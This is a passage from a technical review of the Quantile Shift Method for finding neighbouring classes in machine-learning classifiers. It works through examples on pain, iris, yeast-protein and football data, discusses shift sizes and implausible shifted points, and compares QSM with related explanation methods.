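If a shift changes the predicted class from A to B for none of 2,500 randomly sampled patients, we can say with 95% confidence that it would do so for fewer than about 0.12% of such patients. This may be all a physician needs to know. However, it limits only the proportion of patients affected, and the two regions may still share a long boundary in a part of the feature space with hardly any patients. Gerharz and colleagues write that proving a class has no direct neighbours would require filling its whole region with data points and moving them in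 infinitely small steps. Sampling cannot do that, although exact methods can settle the question for some kinds of model.

### Counts depend on the data near a boundary

A larger count reliably indicates a longer boundary only when the data points are spread evenly, as the patients are in the adapted pain model. There, raising x1 by 0.1 moves 75 patients from medium to high pain across a boundary of length 0.3, and lowering x2 by 0.1 moves 175 patients from high to medium pain across a boundary of length 0.7. Both shifts move 250 patients per unit of boundary length.

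The match disappears when the data are uneven. For example, the model and the distribution of x1 could stay the same while 60% of patients have x2 above 0.7 and only 10% have x2 below 0.3, independently of x1. Raising x1 by 0.1 would then move 150 patients from medium to high pain and 25 from medium to no pain, even though the two boundaries still have the same length.

Suppose the analyst raises only x1, by $v$ places, and no two patients have the same value of x1. For any cut-off on x1 with at least $v$ patients below it and at least one above, the $v$ patients ranked just below the cut-off cross it, so the number crossing does not depend on where the cut-off lies. In the original pain example, 250 patients must cross the cut-off on x1. Only 145 change class, so the other 105 cross it where the prediction is medium pain on both sides.

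The number of crossings is fixed, so the counts depend only on which classes those patients have on either side of the cut-off. The counts therefore reflect how the other features are distributed among patients near the cut-off.

In learning theory, *Polynomial-Time Robust Multiclass Linear Classification under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) measures the boundary between each pair of classes by a "mass" rather than by length, for data that follow a normal distribution. A migration count is a rough empirical counterpart to such a mass, measured in one direction and with a finite step.

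Gerharz and colleagues describe the neighbours in their chord diagrams as "most important" when many data points reach them. That is reasonable if importance means the number of cases that a small change would affect. But the number of cases would be a poor guide for someone looking for rare but serious errors, such as a narrow region where a medical model wrongly predicts "no pain". For that purpose, a count of 1 may deserve more attention than a count of 75.

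The points that change class may also be worth examining one by one, because predictions near a boundary tend to be less reliable. *Structure of Classifier Boundaries* (2022) examines a classifier for 5,869 DNA reads (short stretches of sequenced DNA). Of the reads the classifier got wrong, 64.66% lay on a decision boundary, compared with 22.81% of those it got right. The result concerns one classifier and uses a different test for being on the boundary, but it suggests that an analyst who has true labels could usefully check whether the model's original predictions for the migrating points were correct.

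### Choosing the shift size

A shorter shift is less likely to skip a class, but fewer points reach a boundary. In the pain model, the shortest shift, raising x1 by one place, takes exactly one patient across the cut-off at 0.3. That patient can reveal either high pain or no pain as a neighbour of medium pain, but not both, and has a 40% chance of crossing along the arm and revealing neither.

With a shift of $v$ places, $v$ patients cross. Each has a 30% chance of moving to high pain and a 30% chance of moving to no pain, so the chance of finding both neighbours is

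$$1 - 2 \times 0.7^v + 0.4^v.$$

This is 67% for five places, 94% for ten and 99.8% for twenty. Twenty places among 2,500 patients is a $q$ of 0.008, a shift far too small to skip over a class in this model. Gerharz and colleagues also recommend, in general, a $q$ slightly larger than the minimum, because a class can have several neighbours in the same direction.

How short a shift must be to avoid skipping a class depends on the model as well as the data. In their example of children and sports, Gerharz and colleagues consider it very unlikely that $q = 0.01$ skips a class among 100 children, where it is a shift of one rank, but more likely among 10,000, where it is a shift of 100. The gain in height is about the same in both cases, so the difference seems to arise because they also retrain the model. A model trained on 100 children has no data between the heights of two adjacent children,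 so it is unlikely to place another class in that gap, but a model trained on 10,000 may have learned one there. If the analyst kept the old model and used the additional children only for the shifts, a shift of 100 ranks would be roughly as safe as one rank was before.

Someone who wants to know which classes are direct neighbours in the larger group should start with a shift of one rank, $q = 0.0001$, and increase it gradually. The shift can stay at $q = 0.01$ if the question is what would happen if children were a few centimetres taller, because a class that covers only a few millimetres of height matters little there.

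Running QSM with a series of shift sizes gives more information than any single matrix. When Gerharz and colleagues did this with real data on yeast proteins, the number of neighbours found first rose with $q$ and later fell. In the pain model, the change from high pain to no pain appears only when x2 falls by more than 0.4, which is the width of the arm between the two regions. A pair that appears only at large shifts may therefore not be neighbours. It could also be a real pair with few data points near the shared boundary, so the analyst has to check how the points that changed class were classified at smaller shifts.

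One way to do this is to follow each point one place at a time and record the first new class it enters. When only one feature is shifted, this procedure can skip a class only if the class fits entirely between two adjacent observed values. This requires more predictions. Following 2,500 patients for 750 places takes 1,875,000 runs of the model, which is trivial for a small decision tree but may be slow or expensive for a large neural network.

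### Why neighbouring pairs do not form an order

Raising a feature may move some points from class A to class B and others from B to C even when the classes are not arranged in the order A, B, C, with C at the highest values. Gerharz and colleagues constructed an example of this with ten data points.

Their feature space has two features, x1 and x2, and the model predicts class B almost everywhere. It predicts C in a small patch where both features are low and A in a small patch where both are high. They raise x1 by one place and leave x2 unchanged.

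| Before the shift | A after | B after | C after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 2 |

One point leaves the right side of A's patch and enters B. Another point, far away, starts to the left of C's patch and moves into it. Both counts are correct, but C lies at lower values of x1 than A, so the apparent order is the reverse of the real one.

The error comes from treating B as a single place. The count from A to B means that B lies above A somewhere, and the count from B to C means that C lies above B somewhere. The two counts can come from different parts of a large B region, or from separate pieces of it. The small sample makes the example more misleading, because with more points the same shift would also have produced changes from C to B and from B to A. A reader who saw changes in both directions would be less likely to infer an order.

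In linear models, however, the inference is sound. Such a model gives each class $k$ a score $w_k \cdot x + b_k$ and predicts the class with the highest score. If one feature rises by $\Delta$, the score of B changes relative to that of A by $(w_B - w_A)\,\Delta$, where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are now the two classes' weights on that feature. A point can move from A to B only if $w_B$ is greater than $w_A$, and then no point can move from B to A when the same feature rises. Gerharz and colleagues likewise remark that such models produce migrations in one direction only. If other points move from B to C, then $w_C$ is greater than $w_B$ and therefore greater than $w_A$. The weights thus order the classes the same way everywhere in the feature space. Trees, forests and neural networks have no such constraint, and neither do linear models with added squares or products of the features.

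Gerharz and colleagues propose using QSM to look for an order among classes. One of their examples is a model that predicts a country's credit rating but treats the ratings as unordered labels. If a slight change in one feature makes the predicted rating jump by several levels, they suggest, the model may need further investigation. Before drawing that conclusion, the analyst should repeat the shift with a smaller $q$, because the first shift may have been large enough to skip the intermediate ratings.

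To test for an order, the analyst can compare the values of the shifted feature across the predicted classes. In the ten-point example, this would probably be enough to show that C lies below A, but following individual points is more informative. As x2 falls, a patient who starts at (0.80, 0.75) goes from high pain to medium pain and then to no pain, so the order holds for that patient. How widely it holds depends on how many other patients go through the same sequence.

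## The method on flower and protein data

Gerharz and colleagues have published two applications of QSM to real data, one to 150 iris flowers in a 2020 preprint and one to 1,484 yeast proteins in a 2024 article. They chose both data sets partly because many data points share the same value of the shifted feature, so they also compare the two ways of treating ties in each application.

### Iris species and petal width

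The iris data cover three species, setosa, versicolor and virginica, with four measurements per flower. Gerharz and colleagues fitted a classification tree using only petal length and petal width, which are good predictors of the species. The tree predicts setosa for 50 flowers, versicolor for 54 and virginica for 46. They then raised petal width by three places ($q = 3/151$) and by six places ($q = 6/151$).

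All the predictions that changed went from versicolor to virginica. When all ties moved together, the predictions for six flowers changed at each shift size. With random ordering, 30 predictions changed over ten repetitions at the smaller shift and 60 at the larger one, or three and six per repetition.

The 150 flowers have only 22 different petal widths, and the widths near the decision boundary explain these numbers. The counts match the usual tree for these data, which predicts setosa if the petal is shorter than 2.45 cm. For longer petals, it predicts versicolor if the width is below 1.75 cm and virginica otherwise. Just below the 1.75 cm cut-off, two flowers have a width of 1.7 cm, four have 1.6 cm and twelve have 1.5 cm. The smallest width above the cut-off is 1.8 cm.

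| Places moved | Changes when all ties move | Changes per repetition with random ordering |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 7 | 18 | 7 |

The rows for three and six places are the published results, and the others follow from the widths and the cut-off. A shift of three places moves the flowers at 1.6 cm past those at 1.7 cm and across the boundary. A shift of six places moves the flowers at 1.5 cm only as far as 1.7 cm, so the count stays at six. A shift of seven places moves all twelve of them to 1.8 cm.

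Gerharz and colleagues conclude that random ordering is more sensitive to $q$, while shifting all ties is arguably a little more robust to small changes in it. That robustness depends on where the ties lie. The count is stable between three and six places but triples at seven.

No setosa flower changed its predicted species, because the setosa region is bounded by petal length alone. Raising the length instead would reveal versicolor as a neighbour. In this tree, setosa also borders virginica, at petals about 2.45 cm long and more than 1.75 cm wide. No flower in the data has a petal that short and that wide, so no small shift would find this border, although it is obvious in a drawing of the partition. The omission hardly matters to a botanist, but it counts as a failure if the goal is to recover the whole partition with QSM.

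### Yeast proteins and the mitochondrial score

The 2024 article addresses a harder problem, predicting which of ten locations in a yeast cell a protein belongs to from eight features computed from its amino acid sequence. Gerharz and colleagues fitted a multinomial logistic regression, a standard statistical model for choosing among several classes. The model has an intercept and eight coefficients for each of nine locations, which makes 9 × 9 = 81 fitted numbers. The tenth location is the reference, with all its values fixed at zero.

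They shifted one feature, "mit", a score based on the first 20 amino acids of the protein. It is designed to separate proteins of the mitochondria (the cell's energy producers) from all others. They raised it by 75 places, a $q$ of 75/1485 or about 0.05, and left the other seven features unchanged. The prediction changed for 58 proteins, about 4% of the total.

| Predicted location before and after | Proteins in the first location before the shift | Changes when all ties move | Changes per repetition with random ordering |
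|---|---|---|---|
| Cytoplasm to mitochondria | 630 | 21 | 19.7 |
| Nucleus to mitochondria | 314 | 21 | 18.9 |
| Membrane (uncleaved signal) to mitochondria | 47 | 6 | 4.8 |
| Outside the cell to mitochondria | 31 | 4 | 4.0 |
| Membrane (no N-terminal signal) to mitochondria | 174 | 2 | 1.4 |
| Vacuole to mitochondria | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Membrane (no N-terminal signal) to membrane (uncleaved signal) | 174 | 2 | 2.0 |
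| Cytoplasm to nucleus | 630 | 1 | 0.9 |
| All changes | | 58 | 52.7 |

Of the 58 changes, 55 are to mitochondria. Gerharz and colleagues note that this is expected, since the score being raised was built to detect mitochondrial proteins. It is a useful sanity check but not much of a discovery about the model. The other three changes belong to two pairs they had not expected, cytoplasm to nucleus and one membrane class to another.

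The shift moves about 13% of the proteins predicted to be outside the cell and 13% of those in the uncleaved-signal membrane class, but only 7% of those in the nucleus and 3% of those in the cytoplasm. The cytoplasm and the nucleus look like the closest neighbours of the mitochondria by raw count because they are larger classes. The percentages are probably a better guide to which classes are most easily mistaken for mitochondrial.

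The two tie procedures find the same eight pairs. Random ordering gives slightly lower counts, and a single run of it could have missed a pair. Cytoplasm to nucleus occurred nine times in ten repetitions, so at least one repetition did not find it.

The difference is larger for tiny shifts. The 1,484 proteins have only 78 different values of mit, an average of 19 proteins per value, so shifting all ties together moves large blocks at once. When Gerharz and colleagues increased $q$ in small steps, the number of changed predictions started higher when all ties moved, while random ordering gave a much smoother curve.

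Gerharz and colleagues also counted how many pairs of classes QSM finds at each shift size from one place to 1,484. It finds six pairs at the smallest shift. The number rises to a peak of 20 when $q$ is about 0.13, a shift of roughly 190 places, and can fall after that. They take the rise as a sign that very small shifts miss some direct neighbours, and the fall as a sign that some points overshoot their neighbours.

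Both readings are plausible, but the peak of 20 is not a count of direct neighbours, because some pairs may appear only when a shift skips a class. The published curve gives only the number of pairs at each $q$, so it does not show how many of the 14 additional pairs are real borders. For this model, a short calculation can settle the question.

### Why the yeast predictions move in one direction only

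None of the eight pairs in the table also occurs in reverse. For instance, the predicted location of 21 proteins changes from the nucleus to the mitochondria, and none of the 227 proteins already predicted to be mitochondrial changes class. The regression is linear, so the same would hold for any data set and shift size.

If all features except mit stay fixed, everything in a location's score that does not involve mit is a constant for that protein. With $m$ for the value of mit, the score of location $k$ is a straight line:

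$$s_k(m) = a_k + b_k m.$$

The slope $b_k$ is the fitted coefficient of mit for location $k$ and is the same for every protein. The constant $a_k$ contains the intercept and the other seven features, so it differs between proteins.

As in any linear model, a rise in $m$ can move a protein from location A to location B only if $b_B > b_A$, which here means that B's line is the steeper one. (If the slopes are equal, the lines are parallel and the gap between them never changes. The prediction could then switch only between two exactly tied scores.) The lines cross where $s_A = s_B$, which gives

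$$m^* = \frac{a_A - a_B}{b_B - b_A}.$$

Two straight lines with different slopes cross only once, so after mit passes $m^*$, the protein's predicted location cannot return to A as mit rises further. It can change only to a location with an even larger coefficient.

For example, a hypothetical protein with three possible locations could have scores of 0 for the cytoplasm, $-0.6 + 2m$ for the nucleus and $-3 + 8m$ for the mitochondria.

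| Value of mit | Cytoplasm | Nucleus | Mitochondria | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0 | -0.04 | -0.76 | cytoplasm |
| 0.35 | 0 | 0.10 | -0.20 | nucleus |
| 0.42 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.36 | mitochondria |

The prediction changes at 0.3 and again at 0.4. A shift from 0.28 to 0.42 would therefore be recorded as a move from the cytoplasm to the mitochondria, skipping the nucleus. If a second protein has a lower constant for the nucleus, $-0.9$ instead of $-0.6$, its prediction goes straight from the cytoplasm to the mitochondria at 0.375, because the nucleus never has the highest score. Some of the 21 real proteins that moved from the cytoplasm to the mitochondria may have passed through the nucleus, and others may have moved directly. We can tell these cases apart from the crossing points but not from the migration matrix.

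The same reasoning turns the published matrix into statements about the coefficients. The moves from cytoplasm to nucleus and from nucleus to mitochondria imply

$$b_{\text{cytoplasm}} < b_{\text{nucleus}} < b_{\text{mitochondria}}.$$

Similarly, the coefficient for mitochondria is larger than those for the vacuole, for proteins outside the cell, and for membrane proteins with an uncleaved N-terminal signal. Membrane proteins without an N-terminal signal have a smaller coefficient than those with an uncleaved one.

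The matrix implies an order for only 8 of the 45 possible pairs of locations. It does not place the peroxisome, the endoplasmic reticulum or the third membrane class, because no protein moved into or out of these classes.

An analyst with access to the fitted model can get the complete order by sorting ten numbers, the nine coefficients and the reference's zero. The analyst can also find the direct neighbours along mit without QSM, by drawing the ten lines for each protein and following whichever line is on top from the lowest observed value of mit to the highest. Every change of line is a direct border. This procedure doesn't require choosing $q$ and can't skip a class.

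QSM shows how many real proteins, if any, lie near the border in question, which the sorted coefficients cannot show. The coefficients give only the direction of any possible move. For example, their order permits the class change seen in the membrane proteins, and the matrix adds that it happens to two proteins out of 174 when the score rises slightly.

### The case against effect plots and effect stars

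Gerharz and colleagues motivate the yeast analysis by criticising two existing ways of displaying a multinomial regression. An effect plot shows how the predicted probability of each class changes as one feature varies while the others stay fixed, by default at their means. An effect star, which Schauberger and Gerhard Tutz developed in 2012, draws one feature's coefficients as a star so that the reader can compare all classes at a glance.

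Holding the other features fixed can hide whole classes, as it does in the pain model when x2 stays at its mean. Gerharz and colleagues add that an effect plot may rely on combinations of values that are unlikely or impossible. In the yeast data, for example, one of the eight features records only whether a certain short sequence is present in the protein, so no protein can have the feature's mean value.

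Effect stars have a different weakness because they show a feature's coefficients separately from the intercepts and the other features. As the formula for $m^*$ shows, the position of a border depends on the constants $a_k$ as much as on the slopes. A location with a large coefficient for mit but a very low intercept might not be predicted for any realistic protein. Rare classes tend to have low intercepts, so the problem is worst when the classes differ greatly in size.

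QSM avoids both problems by starting from real proteins and recording the final predicted class. These are good arguments, but the article does not test them by showing an effect plot or an effect star of the yeast model next to the QSM results. An effect plot also displays gradual changes in probability, which QSM discards. An analyst can also draw several effect plots, holding the other features at different values or at the values of an actual protein.

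Gerharz and colleagues go further and write that an imbalance between classes does not affect QSM. This seems too strong. The model predicts the endoplasmic reticulum for only five proteins, and none of them changed. If those five were a random sample, the share of all such proteins that would change could be as high as 45%, at the 95% confidence level. For the 227 mitochondrial proteins, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 1.3%. QSM does represent small classes, which a single effect plot may not, but it provides much less evidence about them.

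### How far the method has been tested

The argument for QSM is that some models are too complex to read, such as a forest with 500 trees, but neither paper applies it to such a model. The iris tree uses two features and fits in a single drawing. The yeast regression is harder to understand, but its borders come from linear functions.

An earlier master's thesis on the performance data of football players, *Positionsbezogene Leistungsdatenanalyse von Fußballspielern* (Gerharz, 2019), partly fills this gap. It introduced a method for finding which playing positions are neighbours on one statistic, such as distance run, given the others. The thesis used 1,980 season records from 407 players in the Bundesliga, Germany's top division, and fitted both a multinomial regression and a random forest. Gerharz concluded from several interpretation methods together that the effects in the two models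 were very similar. This gives some support to the idea that such methods can handle a forest, but the agreement does not show that the method found the right neighbours in either model.

The main thing still to be measured is how accurately QSM identifies neighbouring classes. In the pain example, the counts agree with the known partition, but that model has only two features and three classes. Gerharz and colleagues do not report, for any model, what share of the true neighbouring pairs QSM finds or how many of the pairs it reports are false. They also do not test how these figures change with the number of features or data points.

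The yeast example also omits two checks that the article recommends. Gerharz and colleagues advise readers to evaluate a model before interpreting it, because the neighbours found in a bad model describe only that model, but they do not report how accurate the yeast regression is. They also advise repeating a shift in the opposite direction when the aim is to find realistic neighbours, but they report no downward shift of mit. Without these checks, the 58 changes are evidence only about the regression.

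*Contextual Shift Method (CSM)*, a six-page conference paper by Schmitz, Wilmes and colleagues (2023), is the one follow-up. Schmitz and colleagues report that their modified version of QSM creates fewer artificial points in regions with little data. This addresses a real weakness, but it concerns only where the shifted points land. Gerharz is one of the paper's five authors, and nobody outside this circle seems to have published an application of QSM since the journal article appeared in 2024, although its code is public.

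A better test could use the same data. For the yeast regression, the crossing points give every direct border that each of the 1,484 proteins meets as mit rises. Comparing these borders with the 20 pairs found at $q \approx 0.13$ would show how many of the pairs are direct borders and how many result from skipped classes. Repeating the comparison at smaller shifts would show which borders QSM misses. The calculation is longer for a forest but still feasible along one feature, because the prediction can change only at the cut-offs used in its trees.

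## Shifted points that could not exist

QSM gives a shifted feature only values that occur in the data, but it does not check whether the new value can occur alongside the unchanged values of the other features.

### Possible values in an impossible combination

Gerharz and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a football player's position from features that include shots on target and goals. If a player scored from his only shot on target, raising his goals by one gives him two goals from one shot on target. Each value is common on its own, but the combination is impossible because every goal also counts as a shot on target. The model will still predict a position for this player, and if it differs from the original one, the migration matrix will include a change of class that no real player could undergo.

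The same article's general advice is to start with small shifts, on the assumption that very small ones do not create impossible observations. That assumption fails here because goals come in whole numbers, so the smallest possible shift is one goal.

The example also qualifies a claim from the yeast analysis. Gerharz and colleagues write that QSM takes the interdependence of the features into account because it uses real data points. That is true of the points before the shift, but each shifted point mixes real and substituted values, and half of every comparison depends on the shifted point.

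### How far one shift can stray from the data

Few features obey a rule as strict as the one for goals and shots, but many are strongly correlated. Suppose that x1 and x2 each follow a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1) and have a correlation of 0.9. One might think of height and arm span. Among cases with the same x2, the values of x1 follow a narrower bell curve:

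$$x_1 \mid x_2 \sim N\big(0.9\,x_2,\ 1 - 0.9^2\big).$$

Its conditional standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.19} = 0.436$. This is a better measure than the ordinary standard deviation of how unusual a combination of feature values is.

Take a case at the 94th percentile of both features, where x1 and x2 are both 1.555. The expected x1 for this x2 is 1.399, so the case lies 0.36 conditional standard deviations above it, which is unremarkable. A shift of $q = 0.05$ moves x1 to the 99th percentile, 2.326, and leaves x2 alone. The distance is now

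$$\frac{2.326 - 1.399}{0.436} = 2.13.$$

Among cases with this x2, 36% have an x1 at least as high as the original value, but fewer than 2% have one as high as the new value.

The same $q$ does much less harm in the middle of the data. In the table below, each case starts at the same percentile on both features, and only x1 moves. The last column gives the expected number of real cases, in a sample of 2,500, within 0.1 of the new point on both features.

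| Starting percentile | Step in x1 | Distance before (conditional SDs) | Distance after (conditional SDs) | Real cases near the new point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.29 | 34 |
| 80th | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.64 | 21 |
| 90th | 0.36 | 0.29 | 1.13 | 8 |
| 94th | 0.77 | 0.36 | 2.13 | 1 |
| 95th | 1.81 | 0.38 | 4.52 | 0 |

The steps grow because a small quantile shift changes a value by roughly $q / f(x)$, where $f(x)$ is the density of the data at that value. QSM is designed to do this, but for combinations of features it means that the longest steps start where the fewest real cases are nearby. Shifts towards the centre of the data are shorter and safer than shifts away from it. For example, lowering x1 by the same $q$ from the 94th percentile takes it only to 1.23, which is 0.40 conditional standard deviations below the expected value.

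The last row results from capping x1 at its largest observed value. With 2,500 cases, that value would typically be about 3.45, and the top 5% of cases, about 125, are all moved to it. For a case at the 95th percentile of both features, only about one in 300,000 real cases with the same x2 would have an x1 that high. The cap therefore keeps x1 within its observed range but produces some of the least plausible combinations of x1 and x2.

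It also makes the results depend on a single record. If someone had typed a heart rate of 70 as 700, the same shift would give about 125 patients a heart rate of 700. Gerharz and colleagues leave the influence of outliers to future work. Until then, it seems sensible to count the capped points in a separate matrix or leave them out.

With a stronger correlation, even the uncapped shifts produce very implausible points. If the correlation were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the case at the 94th percentile would end up 5.6 conditional standard deviations from its expected value.

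### Why predictions there are arbitrary

Training data provide little information about what a model should predict where there are no data. Suppose one model predicts class B when x1 is above 2 and class A otherwise, while a second model applies the same rule to x2. With the correlation of 0.9, they would agree on about 2,453 of 2,500 real cases. Raising x1 by $q = 0.05$ moves 125 cases from A to B in the first model and none in the second. Each matrix describes its own model correctly, but only the 47 or so real cases on which the models disagree could help a training procedure select between them. With a little noise in the labels, training could easily produce either model.

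Björklund, Henelius and colleagues (2023) give a similar example in *Explaining any black box model using real data*. Their data form two bands, one at x2 ≈ -1 and one at x2 ≈ 1, and two models with different decision boundaries fit these data equally well. The models behave differently in the empty space, so explanations based on points sampled there can attribute a prediction to the wrong feature. Like Gerharz and colleagues, they cite the statistician Giles Hooker's work on extrapolation, and they add that predictions for inputs unlike the training data are often unreliable and have little explanatory value.

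QSM would avoid this gap. No real case has an x2 near 0, so no shift can give a case such a value, and if both bands cover the same range of x1, a case that leaves one band lands among real cases in the other. But QSM can still shift cases into empty regions when each feature is well covered and some combinations are missing, as in the corners on either side of a diagonal cloud of points.

How much this matters depends on the question. If an analyst wants to describe the model, its predictions for strange inputs are as much a part of its behaviour as any others. They can be important if typing errors or tampering may produce such inputs. For example, Björklund and colleagues trained a neural network on handwritten digits and concluded from an explanation of one image that the network recognised a 2 largely by the horizontal stroke at the bottom. To test this, they gave it an image containing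 only such a stroke. Hardly anyone would write a 2 that way, but the network put the probability of a 2 at 66.3% and of a 6 at 25.5%.

A physician may instead want to know which pain levels lie close together for actual patients. A change of class at a combination of feature values that no patient has doesn't help answer that question, even if it describes the model accurately. Björklund and colleagues argue that an explanation cannot always separate the model from the data, which seems right for questions like the physician's.

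### Testing the reverse-shift check

To find realistic neighbours, Gerharz and colleagues propose shifting the feature in both directions. If raising it moves points from class A to class B, the analyst also lowers it to see whether points move from B to A. The first result shows only that real points exist on A's side of the border. If the second shift moves no points from B to A, there may be no real points on B's side, and the neighbourhood would then have no practical use.

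The second shift has to start from the original data. Moving the already shifted points back would prove nothing, because it would mostly return them to where they came from.

The check works on the iris data. Raising petal width by three places changed the predicted species of six flowers from versicolor to virginica. Twelve other flowers have a petal width of 1.8 cm, just above the tree's cut-off of 1.75 cm. If all ties move together, lowering the width by three places takes these twelve to 1.6 cm and changes their predicted species from virginica to versicolor. The two groups also have similar petal lengths, 4.5 to 5.8 cm for the six and 4.8 to 6.3 cm for the twelve, so there are real flowers on both sides of roughly the same stretch of boundary.

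When one class is rare, however, the check can reject a perfectly realistic border. Take the square from the pain model, where the features are independent and every combination can occur, and suppose a model predicts a rare class only if x1 and x2 are both above 0.98. Raising x1 by 0.1 carries about five of 2,500 patients into that corner, so the chance of finding the border is over 99%. Lowering x1 can confirm it only if some patient is in the corner to begin with. On average there is one, and the chance that there is none is

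$$(1 - 0.0004)^{2500} \approx 37\%.$$

The vacuole is such a class in the yeast model, which predicts it for only one protein. Raising that protein's mit score changes the prediction to mitochondria. The pair is confirmed only if lowering the mit score changes the prediction for at least one of the 227 mitochondrial proteins to the vacuole. If none change, the most likely reason might be that the model hardly ever predicts the vacuole.

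The check can also pass when it should fail, because the migration matrix does not record where on the boundary a point crossed. Suppose the football model predicts "striker" for players with two or more goals and "midfielder" for the rest. Raising the goals of the player with one shot on target turns him from a midfielder into a striker, but gives him more goals than shots on target, which is impossible. Lowering the goals of a real striker, who scored twice from five shots on target, turns him into a midfielder. The second change confirms that midfielders and strikers are neighbours, which is true among players with at least two shots on target, but it is not evidence that the first player's crossing was realistic.

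So the reverse shift tests a pair of classes, but the problem lies with individual points. An analyst can test each shifted point directly by looking for real cases close to it that have the same predicted class. For the football player, the analyst would search the data for someone with two goals from one shot on target, and find nobody. This search also involves judgement, because it requires a measure of distance across features with different units. But it checks each point separately, so the analyst would not confuse the striker's crossing with the midfielder's.

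### Flagging unlikely points and shortening the steps

Gerharz and colleagues recommend that the user decide manually which observations count as likely. That is reasonable for a rule about goals and shots, which any football fan could supply. It is much less practical for 1,484 proteins with eight features each, especially since the user may not know which combinations of scores are biologically possible.

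The calculation with correlated features suggests an automatic alternative: estimating the distribution of the shifted feature given all the others. *Explainable Contextual Anomaly Detection* (2023) models such dependencies with quantile regression forests to find unusual records in a data set. These are random forests that estimate a whole distribution instead of one predicted value. They could be used to estimate that the shifted case in the example had moved from the 64th to the 98th percentile of x1 among cases with the same x2. The analyst would still have to choose the percentile at which to discard a point.

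One could also measure $q$ on the conditional distribution from the start. Moving the same case up by 0.05 there, from the 64th to the 69th percentile, raises x1 by only 0.06 instead of 0.77. The new point is then always plausible if the estimated distribution is good. But such short steps reach fewer boundaries, and raising $q$ to compensate brings back some of the unlikely points.

Schmitz and colleagues designed their Contextual Shift Method (CSM) for this problem. In their abstract, they define a "contextual shift" as a meaningful artificial data point and state that QSM does not reliably produce such points, a problem that becomes more relevant as the number of features grows. The abstract does not include the procedure or how many fewer points CSM creates where data are sparse. Creating fewer of these points would not be enough to show an improvement, since any method can do that by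 moving points less. Showing an improvement would require comparing how many realistic borders each method finds for the same number of implausible points.

Daniel Apley and Jingyu Zhu designed accumulated local effects (ALE) as an alternative to partial dependence plots for correlated features. The method divides a feature's range into intervals, usually with the same number of cases in each. For every case, the analyst runs the model twice, with the feature set first to the lower end of the case's interval and then to the upper end. The average difference between the two predictions in each interval is the local effect, and adding these effects up from left to right produces a curve.

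With twenty intervals, the case at the 94th percentile falls in the interval between the 90th and 95th percentiles. ALE therefore evaluates it at 0.27 conditional standard deviations below its expected value and at 0.56 above, compared with 2.13 above for QSM. The highest interval, however, stretches from 1.64 to the largest observed value, about 3.45, so its upper end is as implausible as QSM's cap.

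An ALE curve shows how a predicted probability changes, not which classes are neighbours. But an analyst could use the same two predictions per case to count changes of class, which would give a separate migration matrix for each interval. Unlike a single matrix, these would show where along the feature's range each pair of classes meets.

### Moving along the data, or not moving at all

A more ambitious approach, used in *MeLIME* (Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues, 2020), modifies LIME to generate new points that follow the structure of the data. The simplest generator picks a real data point within a chosen radius of the case to be explained and adds a small random displacement to it. This becomes ineffective when there are many features, so another generator compresses the data into a few dimensions, generates points there and converts them back. A third does something similar with a neural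 network trained to compress and reconstruct the data.

Botari and colleagues tested the simplest generator on a spiral. A neural network learned to predict, almost perfectly, the length of the spiral up to each of 10,000 points from the point's two coordinates, x1 and x2. At (0, 8) the spiral runs nearly horizontally, so a small step along it changes x1 much more than x2. LIME rated x2 as more important because it had sampled points in the empty space between the spiral's arms, where the network's output was meaningless. Their own method gave the expected answer that x1 matters more and that lowering it increases the length. The comparison covers only one point on a toy problem with a numerical output, so it illustrates the danger of unrealistic points but is weaker evidence of how often the remedy works.

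Following the data has a drawback for QSM. If x1 rises from 1.55 to 2.33 in the correlated example, a realistic case would also have an x2 about 0.69 higher, so the analyst can no longer say that x1 alone was responsible for a change in the predicted class. When features are strongly correlated, larger steps cannot both hold the other features fixed and stay among realistic cases. Some questions of the form "what if only this feature were higher?" therefore cannot be answered from the data.

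Björklund and colleagues avoid artificial points. Their method, SLISE, fits a simple linear formula that passes through the case to be explained and matches the model's output, within a chosen tolerance, for as many other real cases as possible. They use it on simulated particle collisions, where a neural network predicts whether a quark or a gluon produced a spray of particles (a jet). Changing one measurement of a jet could violate the conservation of energy. Generating valid jets would require detailed physical knowledge or a second machine-learning model, which would also need explaining.

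Björklund and colleagues compared SLISE with LIME and SHAP (another widely used method, which scores each feature's contribution to a prediction), and SLISE's formulas held for the most other real cases. When the jets were presented as images, SLISE was also the only method that consistently identified the pixels that mattered. They tested this by altering the pixels and measuring the change in the prediction, which they acknowledge relies on artificial inputs. SLISE was less consistent between runs on data sets with few cases relative to the number of features.

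SLISE explains single predictions and does not map neighbouring classes, but an analyst could apply the same principle to map them by searching for pairs of real cases that have different predicted classes, clearly different values of one feature, and similar values of all the others. This search would never return a player with two goals from one shot on target, but it would often return nothing. In the example with two features, a sample of 2,500 contains about one real case near the point that QSM creates from the 94th percentile, and with eight features there would usually be none. A missing pair could mean that the combination is impossible, or only that nobody has recorded it yet.

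## Other perturbation methods and what each shows of the class regions

QSM is one of several methods that change an input and run the model again. They differ in what they change and what they record, so each shows something different about the same class regions. To compare them, consider a patient from the adapted pain model with x1 = 0.25 and x2 = 0.9, for whom the model predicts medium pain. The high-pain region begins just to the right, where x1 exceeds 0.3. Raising x1 by a quantile shift of 0.1 moves the patient to about (0.35, 0.9), and the migration matrix records a change from medium to high pain.

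Some of the other methods need probabilities as well as labels. Suppose the model is a decision tree that always gives its predicted class a probability of 0.8 and the other two classes 0.1 each. This patient's probability of high pain is then 0.1 and jumps to 0.8 when x1 passes 0.3.

### Sweeping one feature across its range

An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve, which Goldstein and colleagues introduced in 2015, shows how the prediction for one data point changes as one feature runs through a series of values and the others stay fixed. For this patient, the curve for high pain is

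$$\mathrm{ICE}(z) = \hat f(z,\ 0.9),$$

where $z$ replaces x1 and $\hat f$ is the predicted probability of high pain. The curve is flat at 0.1 up to $z = 0.3$ and flat at 0.8 from there to the right edge of the square.

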